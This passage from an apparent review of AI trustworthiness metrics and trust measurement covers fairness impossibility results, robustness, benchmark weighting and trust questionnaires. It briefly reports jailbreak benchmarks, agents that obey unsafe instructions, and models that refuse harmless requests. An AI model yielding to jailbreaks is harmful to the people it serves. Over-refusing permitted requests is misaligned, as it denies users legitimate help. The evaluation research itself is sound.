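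Developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. They also note that many benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", which rewards a model for guessing.

### Fairness gaps

To measure group fairness, a tester needs the system's decisions, the group each person belongs to and, for most measures, what the right decision would have been. The tester then computes a rate for each group and compares the rates.

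| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Needs the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (or demographic parity) | The share of people whom the system selects or flags | No |
| Error rate balance (or equalised odds) | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | Yes |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged people for whom the flag is right | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | How often people with the same score have the predicted outcome | Yes |

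Statistical parity is easiest to check because it does not require reliable outcome data, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) says that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment law is a version of it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. But an employer could satisfy the rule by choosing the best candidates from one group and random candidates from another.

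Testers can report a gap between groups as a difference or a ratio, and the choice affects how serious the gap looks. False positive rates of 20% and 5% differ by 15 percentage points, while rates of 2% and 0.5% differ by only 1.5, but in both cases one group's rate is four times the other's.

A harder problem is that a system usually can't satisfy all of these measures at once. For example, a program that flags defendants as likely to reoffend might be tested on 1,000 people from each of two groups. Half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2 reoffend. In both groups, the program misses 20% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It treats the groups alike on those two measures, but it wrongly flags 20% of the people in Group 1 who don't reoffend, compared with 5% in Group 2.

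In Group 1, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In Group 2, 200 people reoffend. The program flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2.

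Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, another name for precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group 1 and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group 2. The formula follows from counting people in the four possible categories, so it holds for any method of making yes-or-no decisions. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

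The developer could lower Group 1's false positive rate to 5%, but this would create another inequality. If the program still caught 80% of the reoffenders, 94% of flags would be correct in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2. If 80% of flags still had to be correct in both groups, the program would have to miss 80% of Group 1's reoffenders.

This explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 people and confirmed both claims. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if PPV and FNR were equal for both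 groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual disparity was larger because the program also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that criteria for scores, such as the 1-to-10 scores COMPAS gives, conflict much as criteria for yes-or-no decisions do. Scores can be calibrated within each group, have the same average in both groups among people who have the predicted outcome, and have the same average in both groups among people who don't, only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. Even satisfying all three conditions approximately requires something close to one of those cases. The result also applies to human judges. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work from particular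 combinations of criteria to finite checklists in general.

Which inequality in error rates matters most depends on what happens to the people the system flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At the same threshold, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. If a flag means detention, the first group is worse off, because more of its members are detained needlessly. If a flag means a follow-up scan for a disease, the second group is worse off, because the score misses more than half of that group's cases.

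One reply to the impossibility results is that base rates aren't fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), people decide whether to break a rule partly based on how the system will treat them, so changing the rewards or penalties could bring the groups' base rates together. But if following the rule is systematically harder for one group, the rewards or penalties would have to differ between groups, which many people would also call unfair.

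Base rates can also be wrong. Risk tools generally count new arrests as reoffending, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's base rate. A program could then meet a fairness criterion in the data while violating it in reality. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring case in which researchers adjusted the data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures showed parity, but a comparison with data from an audit study showed a disparity of about 10%.

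### Robustness

Ordinary accuracy tests use cases much like the system's training data. Robustness tests use altered or unfamiliar cases, and the result is usually the accuracy on those cases or the share of attacks that succeed. Lipps and Sinthungu (2026) point out in *On the Establishment of Trust* that highly accurate models can fail after small, carefully chosen changes to an input, or when conditions differ from those in training. To test a language model, a tester might take a favourable film review, replace a few words without changing its meaning, add typing errors or rewrite it in the style of Shakespeare, and check whether the model still classifies it as favourable.

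Some testers measure robustness only by whether the answer stays the same. By that measure Program Z, which calls every lesion harmless, would be perfectly robust even though it misses every harmful one. Benchmarks also define robustness differently, so two robustness scores may come from different tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* counts deliberate attacks under safety and reserves "robustness" for repetition, unfamiliar inputs and accidental changes, while other benchmarks include attacks under robustness.

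A robustness score covers only the changes that someone thought to try. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 language models, partly with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. On average, a model scored 47 points higher on the type of attack it handled best than on the type it handled worst. A developer could therefore raise a model's average score just by including more of the attacks it handles well.

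The chance of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If a system has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure is relevant to a user who might stumble on a harmful answer, but it greatly understates the risk from a determined attacker.

### Faithfulness of explanations

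Some programs come with explanations, such as a coloured map showing which parts of a photograph most influenced the result. A second program often produces the explanation by approximating the first, so the explanation may be wrong about how the first program works. According to Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, faithfulness metrics assess whether an explanation matches the program's behaviour when the input changes.

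A simple version of the test hides the parts of the photograph that the explanation marks as important. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 90% probability of being cancer, and the explanation highlights its ragged edge. The tester covers the edge, and the probability falls to 30%. Covering a random area of the same size lowers it only to 85%. The larger drop from covering the edge suggests that the explanation is faithful. The tester repeats this over many photographs and averages the results. A related metric, stability, measures whether similar photographs get similar explanations.

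A weakness of the test is that a photograph with a blank patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may be reacting to the patch rather than to the missing edge.

Faithfulness also measures only how closely an explanation matches the model. If the classifier relied on a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions, an explanation that highlighted the ruler would get a high score. The explanation would help someone who noticed the ruler and understood why it was a problem, but the score doesn't measure whether the model's reasons are medically sound, whether doctors can understand the explanation, or whether it makes people trust the system more.

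The metrics can also conflict. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues note that making a model more robust may reduce its accuracy, adding privacy protection may make it harder to explain, and equalising results between groups may mean treating similar individuals differently.

### Combining the numbers

Developers and buyers often want a single trustworthiness score, and many benchmarks for language models provide one. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT models for problems such as bias, privacy leaks and vulnerability to altered inputs. TrustLLM (2024) covered truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Researchers still use TrustLLM's tests, but newer benchmarks cover more models and more kinds of failure.

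To combine scores, someone has to choose weights, and that choice can change which system ranks higher even when the scores stay the same. Suppose system A scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.60 for privacy, and system B scores 0.80 for both. With equal weights, A's total is 0.775 and B's is 0.80, so B leads. If accuracy counts for 70% and privacy for 30%, A's total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845, and B's is still 0.80. A leads whenever accuracy's weight is above about 57%.

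In real results too, which of two models ranks higher can depend on how much each dimension counts. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) uses TrustLLM to compare small language models, including some made smaller by removing ("pruning") connections. One pruned model averages 61.4% and another 60.5%. The first is worse on ethics, privacy and robustness, but it scores 54.5% for fairness against the second's 38.4%. Fairness counts for a quarter of the average. If it counted for less than about a fifth, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, the second model would rank higher.

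*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a benchmark that generates new test cases so that developers can't train their models on the answers. It scores language models on seven dimensions and takes the plain average. The top three models, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are within 0.11 points of one another on a 100-point scale, which is too small a difference to mean much. In the published results, 16 of the 19 language models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and the averages include it. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a model is trustworthy in all contexts.

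Deniz and colleagues studied the effect of weights. Their benchmark, aiXamine, has 46 tests in nine areas, which normally count equally. They also devised weights for particular uses, such as healthcare weights that emphasise privacy and avoiding false statements. Four different models came first, depending on the weights.

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Research |
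|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 1st | 2nd |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 6th | 5th |
| GPT-4o | 7th | 3rd | 14th | 5th | 1st |

When Deniz and colleagues switched from one set of weights to another, an average of 27% of the pairwise comparisons among the 15 best models reversed. But when they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the four models that lead with equal weights came first in 82% of them. The benchmark is fairly good at separating strong models from weak ones, but much worse at choosing among the strong ones.

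Equally weighted areas still differ in how much they influence a model's overall score. aiXamine gives safety alignment and privacy the same weight, but among its top 20 models, safety alignment scores range from about 85 to 99 and privacy scores range from 48 to 91. Privacy can therefore raise or lower a model's overall score much more than safety alignment can.

An average also doesn't show why a system did badly. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives AI agents a trust score out of 100, based on nine tasks. Sarvam 105B scored 57.6 and usually failed by obeying unsafe instructions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.7 and more often failed by not finishing the task. Someone planning to give an agent access to a bank account might well prefer Llama, despite its lower score. A buyer or regulator could address this by setting a minimum score for each property. If privacy had to be at least 0.70, system A would fail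 however accurate it was.

Some composite scores also combine evidence of very different quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts model developers' own reports and independent test results for ten models on a common scale, and 13 of its 70 basic entries are estimates. The paper acknowledges that a common scale does not make the underlying tests equivalent.

### Whether the numbers measure trustworthiness

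Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale that gives consistent readings is still not a measure of health. For a trustworthiness score, one would want evidence that systems with better scores serve people better in actual use, by those people's own standards.

Such evidence is scarce. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2025 at AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI and society. They found 235 that mentioned trustworthiness and selected 43 that engaged with it in substance. These papers measured it in very different ways. Some used questionnaires or interviews, some counted how often people agreed with a system's answers, some computed figures such as precision and recall, and some relied on documents in which developers describe their systems.

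Mehrotra and colleagues object that this confuses trust with trustworthiness, and that researchers have little theory about how questionnaires and counts of agreement relate to technical metrics. If participants agree with a program 90% of the time, the program may be excellent or the participants may be too trusting.

The review also checked whether the papers had tested their measures, through either verification (evidence that a system meets the stated requirement) or validation (evidence that it does so under real conditions of use). Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly report either. Most of the other nine relied on surveys or user studies, which can show how people see a system but not how well it will work in a hospital.

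The figure needs qualifying because about a third of the papers discuss what trustworthiness ought to be without reporting an empirical study, so some may have had no measure to validate. The review also covers only two conferences and leaves out the large technical ones where researchers publish many of the metrics. But the problem goes beyond poor reporting. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given level of performance represents. A tester can check a classifier's diagnosis against a biopsy but has nothing comparable for checking a trust score of 81.8. They therefore ask developers to justify their choice of properties and metrics and the way they combined them.

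The scores suggest that trustworthiness is not a single quality. In Deniz and colleagues' data, models that avoid false statements also tend to write secure code (*r* = 0.73), but privacy has little connection with most other areas (average absolute correlation of 0.13). Models that resist jailbreaks better also tend to refuse more harmless requests. A composite score could still be useful. A price index combines rent and bread even if their prices move independently, because households pay for both. But its weights come from household spending, and trustworthiness benchmarks seldom have a comparable basis for theirs.

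The best argument for technical metrics is that they can expose defects users cannot see. The melanoma classifier, for example, is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. A doctor who used it on 20 patients with dark skin in a year could expect four errors, rather than the one she would expect at 95% accuracy. She might attribute the difference to bad luck, if she learned of the errors at all. A test on a few thousand photographs would leave little doubt that the classifier is less accurate on dark skin.

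Separate scores can also reveal a problem that an average hides. Deniz and colleagues report that OpenAI's privacy score fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, while its overall score rose by 3.8. The comparison is not quite fair because GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, but the drop in privacy would still matter to a customer about to replace GPT-4o with it.

Their most dramatic result is less certain. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6 for robustness to altered inputs, compared with 56.9 for the original. The researchers attribute the drop to a training method that makes a model too sensitive to small changes. But random guessing would score far higher than 2.6 on questions with two or three possible answers, so part of the drop may come from replies that did not fit the test's format.

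COMPAS is a stronger case. A defendant could see his own score, and his lawyer could perhaps see a few other clients' scores, but neither could have learned from those scores that the false positive rates for black and white defendants were so different. ProPublica needed the records of thousands of people to find that out.

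## How researchers measure the trust that people hold

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so it is harder to find out whether doctors trust a classifier less for patients with dark skin than whether the classifier is less accurate for them. Researchers either ask people about their attitude or watch what they do with a system's output. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

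### Trust and distrust on a questionnaire

The most widely used questionnaire is a scale for trust in automation that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with the trust statements tended strongly to disagree with the distrust statements, and concluded that distrust is the low end of trust. Researchers who accept this reverse the answers to the five distrust statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

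The choice matters when someone has mixed feelings. Suppose one doctor gives every statement a 6 because she finds the classifier impressive but suspects its maker of hiding its failures. Another doctor has barely seen the classifier and gives every statement a 2. Their single scores are 4.33 and 3.67, both near the middle of the scale. Separate scores show that the first doctor has strong trust and strong distrust, and that the second has little of either.

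Scharowski and colleagues tested which way of scoring fits the answers better. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the scale. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. If all 12 answers reflected a single attitude, one group should be enough. One group fitted the data poorly, but two groups, trust and distrust, fitted acceptably. An earlier study of the scale in automation had also found two groups.

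There are theoretical reasons to expect this. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that trust and distrust are different ways of coping with uncertainty. People who trust disregard possible bad outcomes, while people who distrust take precautions against them. A doctor could both trust and distrust the same classifier, accepting its results for ordinary moles but insisting on a biopsy for anything unusual. Scharowski and colleagues add that when a system is bad, it may be better for people to actively distrust it than to simply lack trust in it. Yet by one estimate, only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

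But the trust statements are all positive and the distrust statements are all negative. Some people skim questionnaires or tend to agree with any statement, which can make positive and negative statements form separate groups even if they reflect a single attitude. The result is a good reason to report two scores, but it is weaker evidence that trust and distrust are separate states of mind.

### What validation involves

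Scharowski and colleagues' factor analysis is one part of validation, the process of checking that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Another part is internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different statements agree. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. If a scale has *k* statements and the average correlation between them is *r*, then alpha is roughly:

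α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Many researchers regard an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable and 0.8 as good. But alpha rises with the number of statements, so a long questionnaire can look very reliable even if its statements are only moderately related. With an average correlation of 0.4 between statements, alpha is 0.67 for three statements, 0.87 for ten and 0.95 for thirty.

Answers to a questionnaire can agree with one another without measuring trust, so researchers also check whether the scores correlate with scores on other trust scales and whether they fall when the experimenter makes the system perform worse. They may also test whether scores predict later behaviour, whether the same person gives similar answers a few weeks apart, and whether the statements measure the same thing in different countries.

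A questionnaire's validation applies only to the wording and setting in which it was tested. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers that report experiments on trust in AI. According to Scharowski and colleagues, the review estimated that more than half of publications alter the original questionnaire, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Researchers rarely validate the altered version, even though people's opinion of a technology can depend on what it is called.

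### Trust mixed with perceived trustworthiness

Many questionnaires mix statements about trust with statements about the qualities that might justify it. "I trust the system" expresses an attitude, whereas "The system is reliable" is a judgement of perceived trustworthiness. The family doctor's partner, who thinks the classifier is accurate but does not want to depend on it, would agree only with the second statement. A scale made up mostly of statements about qualities like reliability would give him a high trust score.

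Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate trust from perceived ability, or that they should, since a good opinion of a system's performance may be part of what people mean by trusting it. One three-item scale in their review, which includes "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable", supports this view. Its alpha is 0.97, so by the formula above, the average correlation between its statements must be about 0.92. Participants therefore answered them almost as if they were the same question. But Everett and colleagues also note that perceived ability and trust do not correlate perfectly. The difference is likely to matter most for people like the doctor's partner, and an average over many participants can hide such people.

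The 30-item Trust in AI Scale has separate subscales for global trust ("I trust" the system) and four perceived qualities: ability, integrity, transparency and unbiasedness. Researchers can use these to check whether people who think a system is capable also trust it. The sixth subscale, vigilance, includes the statement "I am careful when using" the system. Agreement with this statement is harder to interpret, because a careful user may distrust the system or may be doing an important job.

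Even a well-validated score does not show how much trust is enough. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to attach meanings to scores on the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale. They showed short videos about facial recognition to 711 people in a study of policing and 227 in a study of payments. Participants completed the scale and then chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers planned to set a range of scores for each description, but had to merge the seven descriptions into four before the average scores for each differed reliably in both studies.

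Beltrão and colleagues consider moderate to high trust ideal and treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. A score of complete trust is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but researchers cannot identify overtrust from a score alone, because even moderate trust is too much for a system that rarely works.

### The System Hallucination Scale

Chatbots can state falsehoods fluently and invent sources for them, which is commonly called hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire on how users perceive this problem. Müller and colleagues say it measures perceived reliability, which is a form of perceived trustworthiness, not trust.

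The scale has five dimensions: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and response to correction. Each has one positive and one negative statement, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a dimension is the positive answer minus the negative answer, divided by 4. If a user agrees that "The response was factually reliable" (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot "frequently generated false or fabricated information" (−2), the accuracy score is (1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

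To check consistency, Müller and colleagues also add the two answers and divide by 4. A user who is neutral about both statements gets 0 for accuracy and 0 on the check. A user who agrees with both also gets 0 for accuracy, but 0.5 on the check. The researchers treat any value more than 0.25 from zero as a possible sign of uncertainty or misunderstanding. On the older trust scale, Scharowski and colleagues would count a similar pattern as trust and distrust at the same time.

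To validate the scale, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, which gave 386 evaluations. They asked each chatbot at least three questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions, such as one about the career of a chemist who did not exist. The scale's internal consistency (alpha) was 0.87. The average score was 0.34 for accuracy and 0.09 for presentation. Users agreed in 23% of the evaluations that the chatbot frequently produced false information, and in 44% that it presented false information in a confident and misleading way.

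These levels are a poor guide to ordinary use, since participants were setting traps for the chatbot. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the traps also made the answers more varied, which tends to raise alpha. The statement "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize" may cause problems outside such a test. Agreement counts in a chatbot's favour, but a user who saw no false information has no sensible way to answer.

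The most important gap in the evidence is that Müller and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots' answers were true, so nobody knows whether the scores match real error rates. Users cannot report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot whose errors were undetectable to them would score well. The researchers propose a study of at least 200 conversations in which experts check the individual facts. They expect a correlation of at least 0.40 between the scale and factual accuracy. Unusually for questionnaire developers, they also commit clearly to a result that would prove them wrong, saying that a correlation below 0.20 would mean the scale needs a new name or a new structure.

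### Measures of behaviour

Instead of asking people about trust, researchers can record what they do. The most common measures are simple fractions.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers | 80 of 100 = 0.8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the system's answer ÷ cases where the person's first answer differed from it | 18 of 30 = 0.6 |
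| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75 |
| Delegation | Tasks handed to the system ÷ tasks the person could have handed over | 15 of 50 = 0.3 |
| Reduced checking | 1 − (outputs checked ÷ outputs used) | 1 − 19/100 = 0.81 |
| Trust game | Money sent to the other player ÷ money available | $6 of $10 = 0.6 |

Agreement with the machine is the easiest measure to record, and some researchers have treated it as trust. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) cites Lai and Tan (2019), who defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. Scharowski objects that this is reliance, not trust.

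Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 lesions. One doctor accepts all 80 correct verdicts and rejects all 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 correct verdicts and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the classifier 80% of the time, but the first doctor is right about all 100 lesions and the second about only 60. The doctors might also have reached many of the same answers without the classifier, so agreement does not necessarily mean that they relied on it.

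The switch fraction avoids this last problem, because participants answer once before they see the system's output and again afterwards. But this makes the experiment less like real work, where people often see the output first. Committing to an answer may also make participants reluctant to change it.

Weight of advice applies the same idea to numerical estimates. If a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, they have moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Someone who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 3. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it has the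 same average as one in which everybody moves halfway to it. A high weight does not mean that the advice helped. If the true value was 45, the person who moved from 40 to 55 increased their error from 5 to 10.

A person who delegates a task hands it over without seeing the answer first, which comes close to the definition of trust as accepting vulnerability. But people also delegate tasks because the work is dull, or because they want somebody or something else to be responsible.

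### Checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as monitoring a partner less often when monitoring is costly. Researchers can observe trust defined this way, for instance by recording how often someone verifies a chatbot's answers. The paper itself presents a mathematical model of users and developers and has no human participants. One type of user in the model checks the developer's behaviour every round until it has been safe several times in a row, then checks only occasionally. If this user checks the first 10 of 100 rounds and, on average, a tenth of the remaining 90, that makes 19 checks and leaves 81 rounds unchecked, for a reduced-checking score of 0.81.

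In practice, people may check a system less because checking has become slower or more expensive, not because they trust the system more. The model also includes users who stop adopting a system after a run of unsafe behaviour and then check it only occasionally. These users check as rarely as trusting users do, so researchers need to know whether people still use the system as well as how often they check it.

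### The trust game

Economists have a standard game for measuring trust between people. One player receives some money, say $10, and chooses how much to send to a second player. The experimenter usually triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending money is risky because the second player could keep it all.

Some researchers have put an AI system in the second player's place. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what temptation the first player is trusting it to resist. A participant who sends $6 may be guessing how somebody programmed the system, or may assume that any money it keeps goes back to the university. Bashir and colleagues object that even when both players are human, the game does not distinguish trust from cooperation, and trust is only one of the reasons people cooperate.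 A generous player might send money without expecting any of it back.

### Appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system at the right times, researchers also need to know the correct answers. One approach measures how often people switch to the system's answer when it is right and their first answer was wrong. It also measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the system is wrong.

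Suppose a doctor disagrees with a classifier about 30 lesions, each either cancerous or harmless. The classifier is right about 20 of them, and she switches to its answer on 12 of those, a rate of 12/20 = 0.6. It is wrong about the other 10, and she keeps her own answer on 4 of those, a rate of 4/10 = 0.4.

| Doctor | Switches when the classifier is right | Holds firm when it is wrong | Correct final answers out of 30 |
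|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor in the example | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 |
| One who never switches | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| One who always switches | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| A more discerning doctor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24 |

The doctor in the example switches to the classifier's answer 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so her switching shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. She still does better than if she had ignored the classifier, because it is right in most of their disagreements, but she would have done better yet by always following it. The more discerning doctor also switches 18 times, so both have a switch fraction of 0.6, even though the more discerning doctor gets 24 answers right and the first doctor gets 16.

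An accurate system makes few errors, so the second fraction is often based on few cases. With 10 cases, a result of 0.4 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 0.7. Researchers can add more errors to the test, but participants then use a less accurate system than the real one. The measure also leaves out cases where the person initially makes the same mistake as the system. It also scores decisions in hindsight. A doctor who has no information of her own about a lesion may be wise to follow a classifier that is right 95% of the time, even when it turns out to be wrong.

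### When attitude and behaviour come apart

Questionnaires and behavioural measures often produce different results. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because they think the risk is high.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that its 6,896 participants, from 12 countries, trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Their preference for human advisers was strongest when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it judged actions by their overall consequences. They moved towards the AI's advice especially when it was based on duties or rules.

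*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on this gap. In the first, 189 people in the United Kingdom read everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice they received, but some participants believed it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the supposed human as more reliable, and also as more trustworthy if the advice was altruistic. But selfish rather than altruistic advice shifted judgements by about 13 points on a 100-point scale under one label and 15 under the other.

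That experiment alone cannot show that the two advisers were equally persuasive, because the margin of error on the difference was about 11 points either way. That conclusion is more credible because Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also found no meaningful difference between human and AI moral advice across four studies.

The second experiment by Landes and colleagues is more convincing. Its 490 participants first questioned a chatbot that gave either sensible or absurd answers. For example, when asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of its advice at −33, compared with 38 for the sensible version. Both groups then saw the same reasonable-looking advice about a dilemma they had already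 judged. The group with the absurd chatbot still trusted it less than the other group trusted the sensible one, and said they were less willing to follow its advice.

Yet the chatbot influenced participants at least as much when it had been absurd as when it had been sensible. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed their judgements about 29 points apart after absurd behaviour and about 24 points apart after sensible behaviour. That difference could easily be chance, but if the bad record weakened the advice at all, the results suggest it did so by no more than about 5 points.

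People do not follow everything a chatbot writes, however. In the third experiment, with 663 participants, a recommendation without reasons persuaded people as much as one with good reasons, but absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient, moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with advice if it seems good enough.

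If so, the participants may have been consistent. They rated the adviser on the questionnaire, but they responded to a particular answer when they revised their judgements. A person can reasonably have a low opinion of an adviser and still accept one of its suggestions. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often call such revisions persuasion rather than trust. The participants also had nothing to lose, since the laptop and the uncle were imaginary.

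In *Toward a Metric for Evaluating Trust in Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti propose calculating trust from how much an AI system's answers change people's decisions, then comparing the result with questionnaires. They suggest testing this on diagnosing Alzheimer's and detecting fraudulent emails. Even if the two measures correlate strongly in those tasks, the experiments on moral advice give reason to doubt that they would do so everywhere.

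### Choosing a measure

Vereschak and colleagues found that the experiments in the 83 papers they reviewed did not fully include the elements that define trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude. They recommend giving participants something to lose and letting them use the system long enough for trust to develop. If participants have nothing at stake, even a good questionnaire may record only their opinion of how well the system works.

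The choice of measure then depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are people willing to depend on this system? | Questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores | Statements about willingness, and a real risk |
| What do users find unreliable about a chatbot's answers? | System Hallucination Scale | Users who know enough to notice errors |
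| Has the way people use a system changed since last year? | Agreement | A similar mix of cases and a similar system in both years |
| How far does advice change a decision? | Switch fraction or weight of advice | An answer from each person before the advice |
| Will people let the system act without seeing its answer? | Delegation | Tasks that people would not simply like to be rid of |
| Have experienced users become less watchful? | Reduced checking | A stable cost of checking, and people who still use the system |
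| Can people tell when the system is wrong? | The two fractions for appropriate reliance | Known correct answers and enough system errors |
| Do people expect another player to return their money? | Trust game | A second player who would gain by keeping it |

A hospital deciding whether to keep its classifier would probably care most about appropriate reliance, because patients are affected by what doctors do rather than how doctors feel about the software. But if doctors refused to use the classifier at all, the hospital could not calculate the two fractions, and a questionnaire or interview would be a better way to find out why they refused.

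## Whether people's trust follows a model's accuracy and stated confidence

A doctor using a classifier may be told how accurate it was in tests, see how it does on her own patients, and get a confidence figure with each answer. Researchers have tested how people respond to each of these cues, mostly with members of the public doing everyday tasks. People tend to trust accurate models more, but they can give a cue too much weight or ignore it, and they often can't tell when a particular answer is wrong.

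### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had participants predict whether someone on a real speed date wanted a second date with their partner. Participants read about both people, including how that person had rated their partner on traits such as attractiveness and sincerity. After making a prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 dates, they learned what percentage they and the model had each got right, and then they did 20 more.

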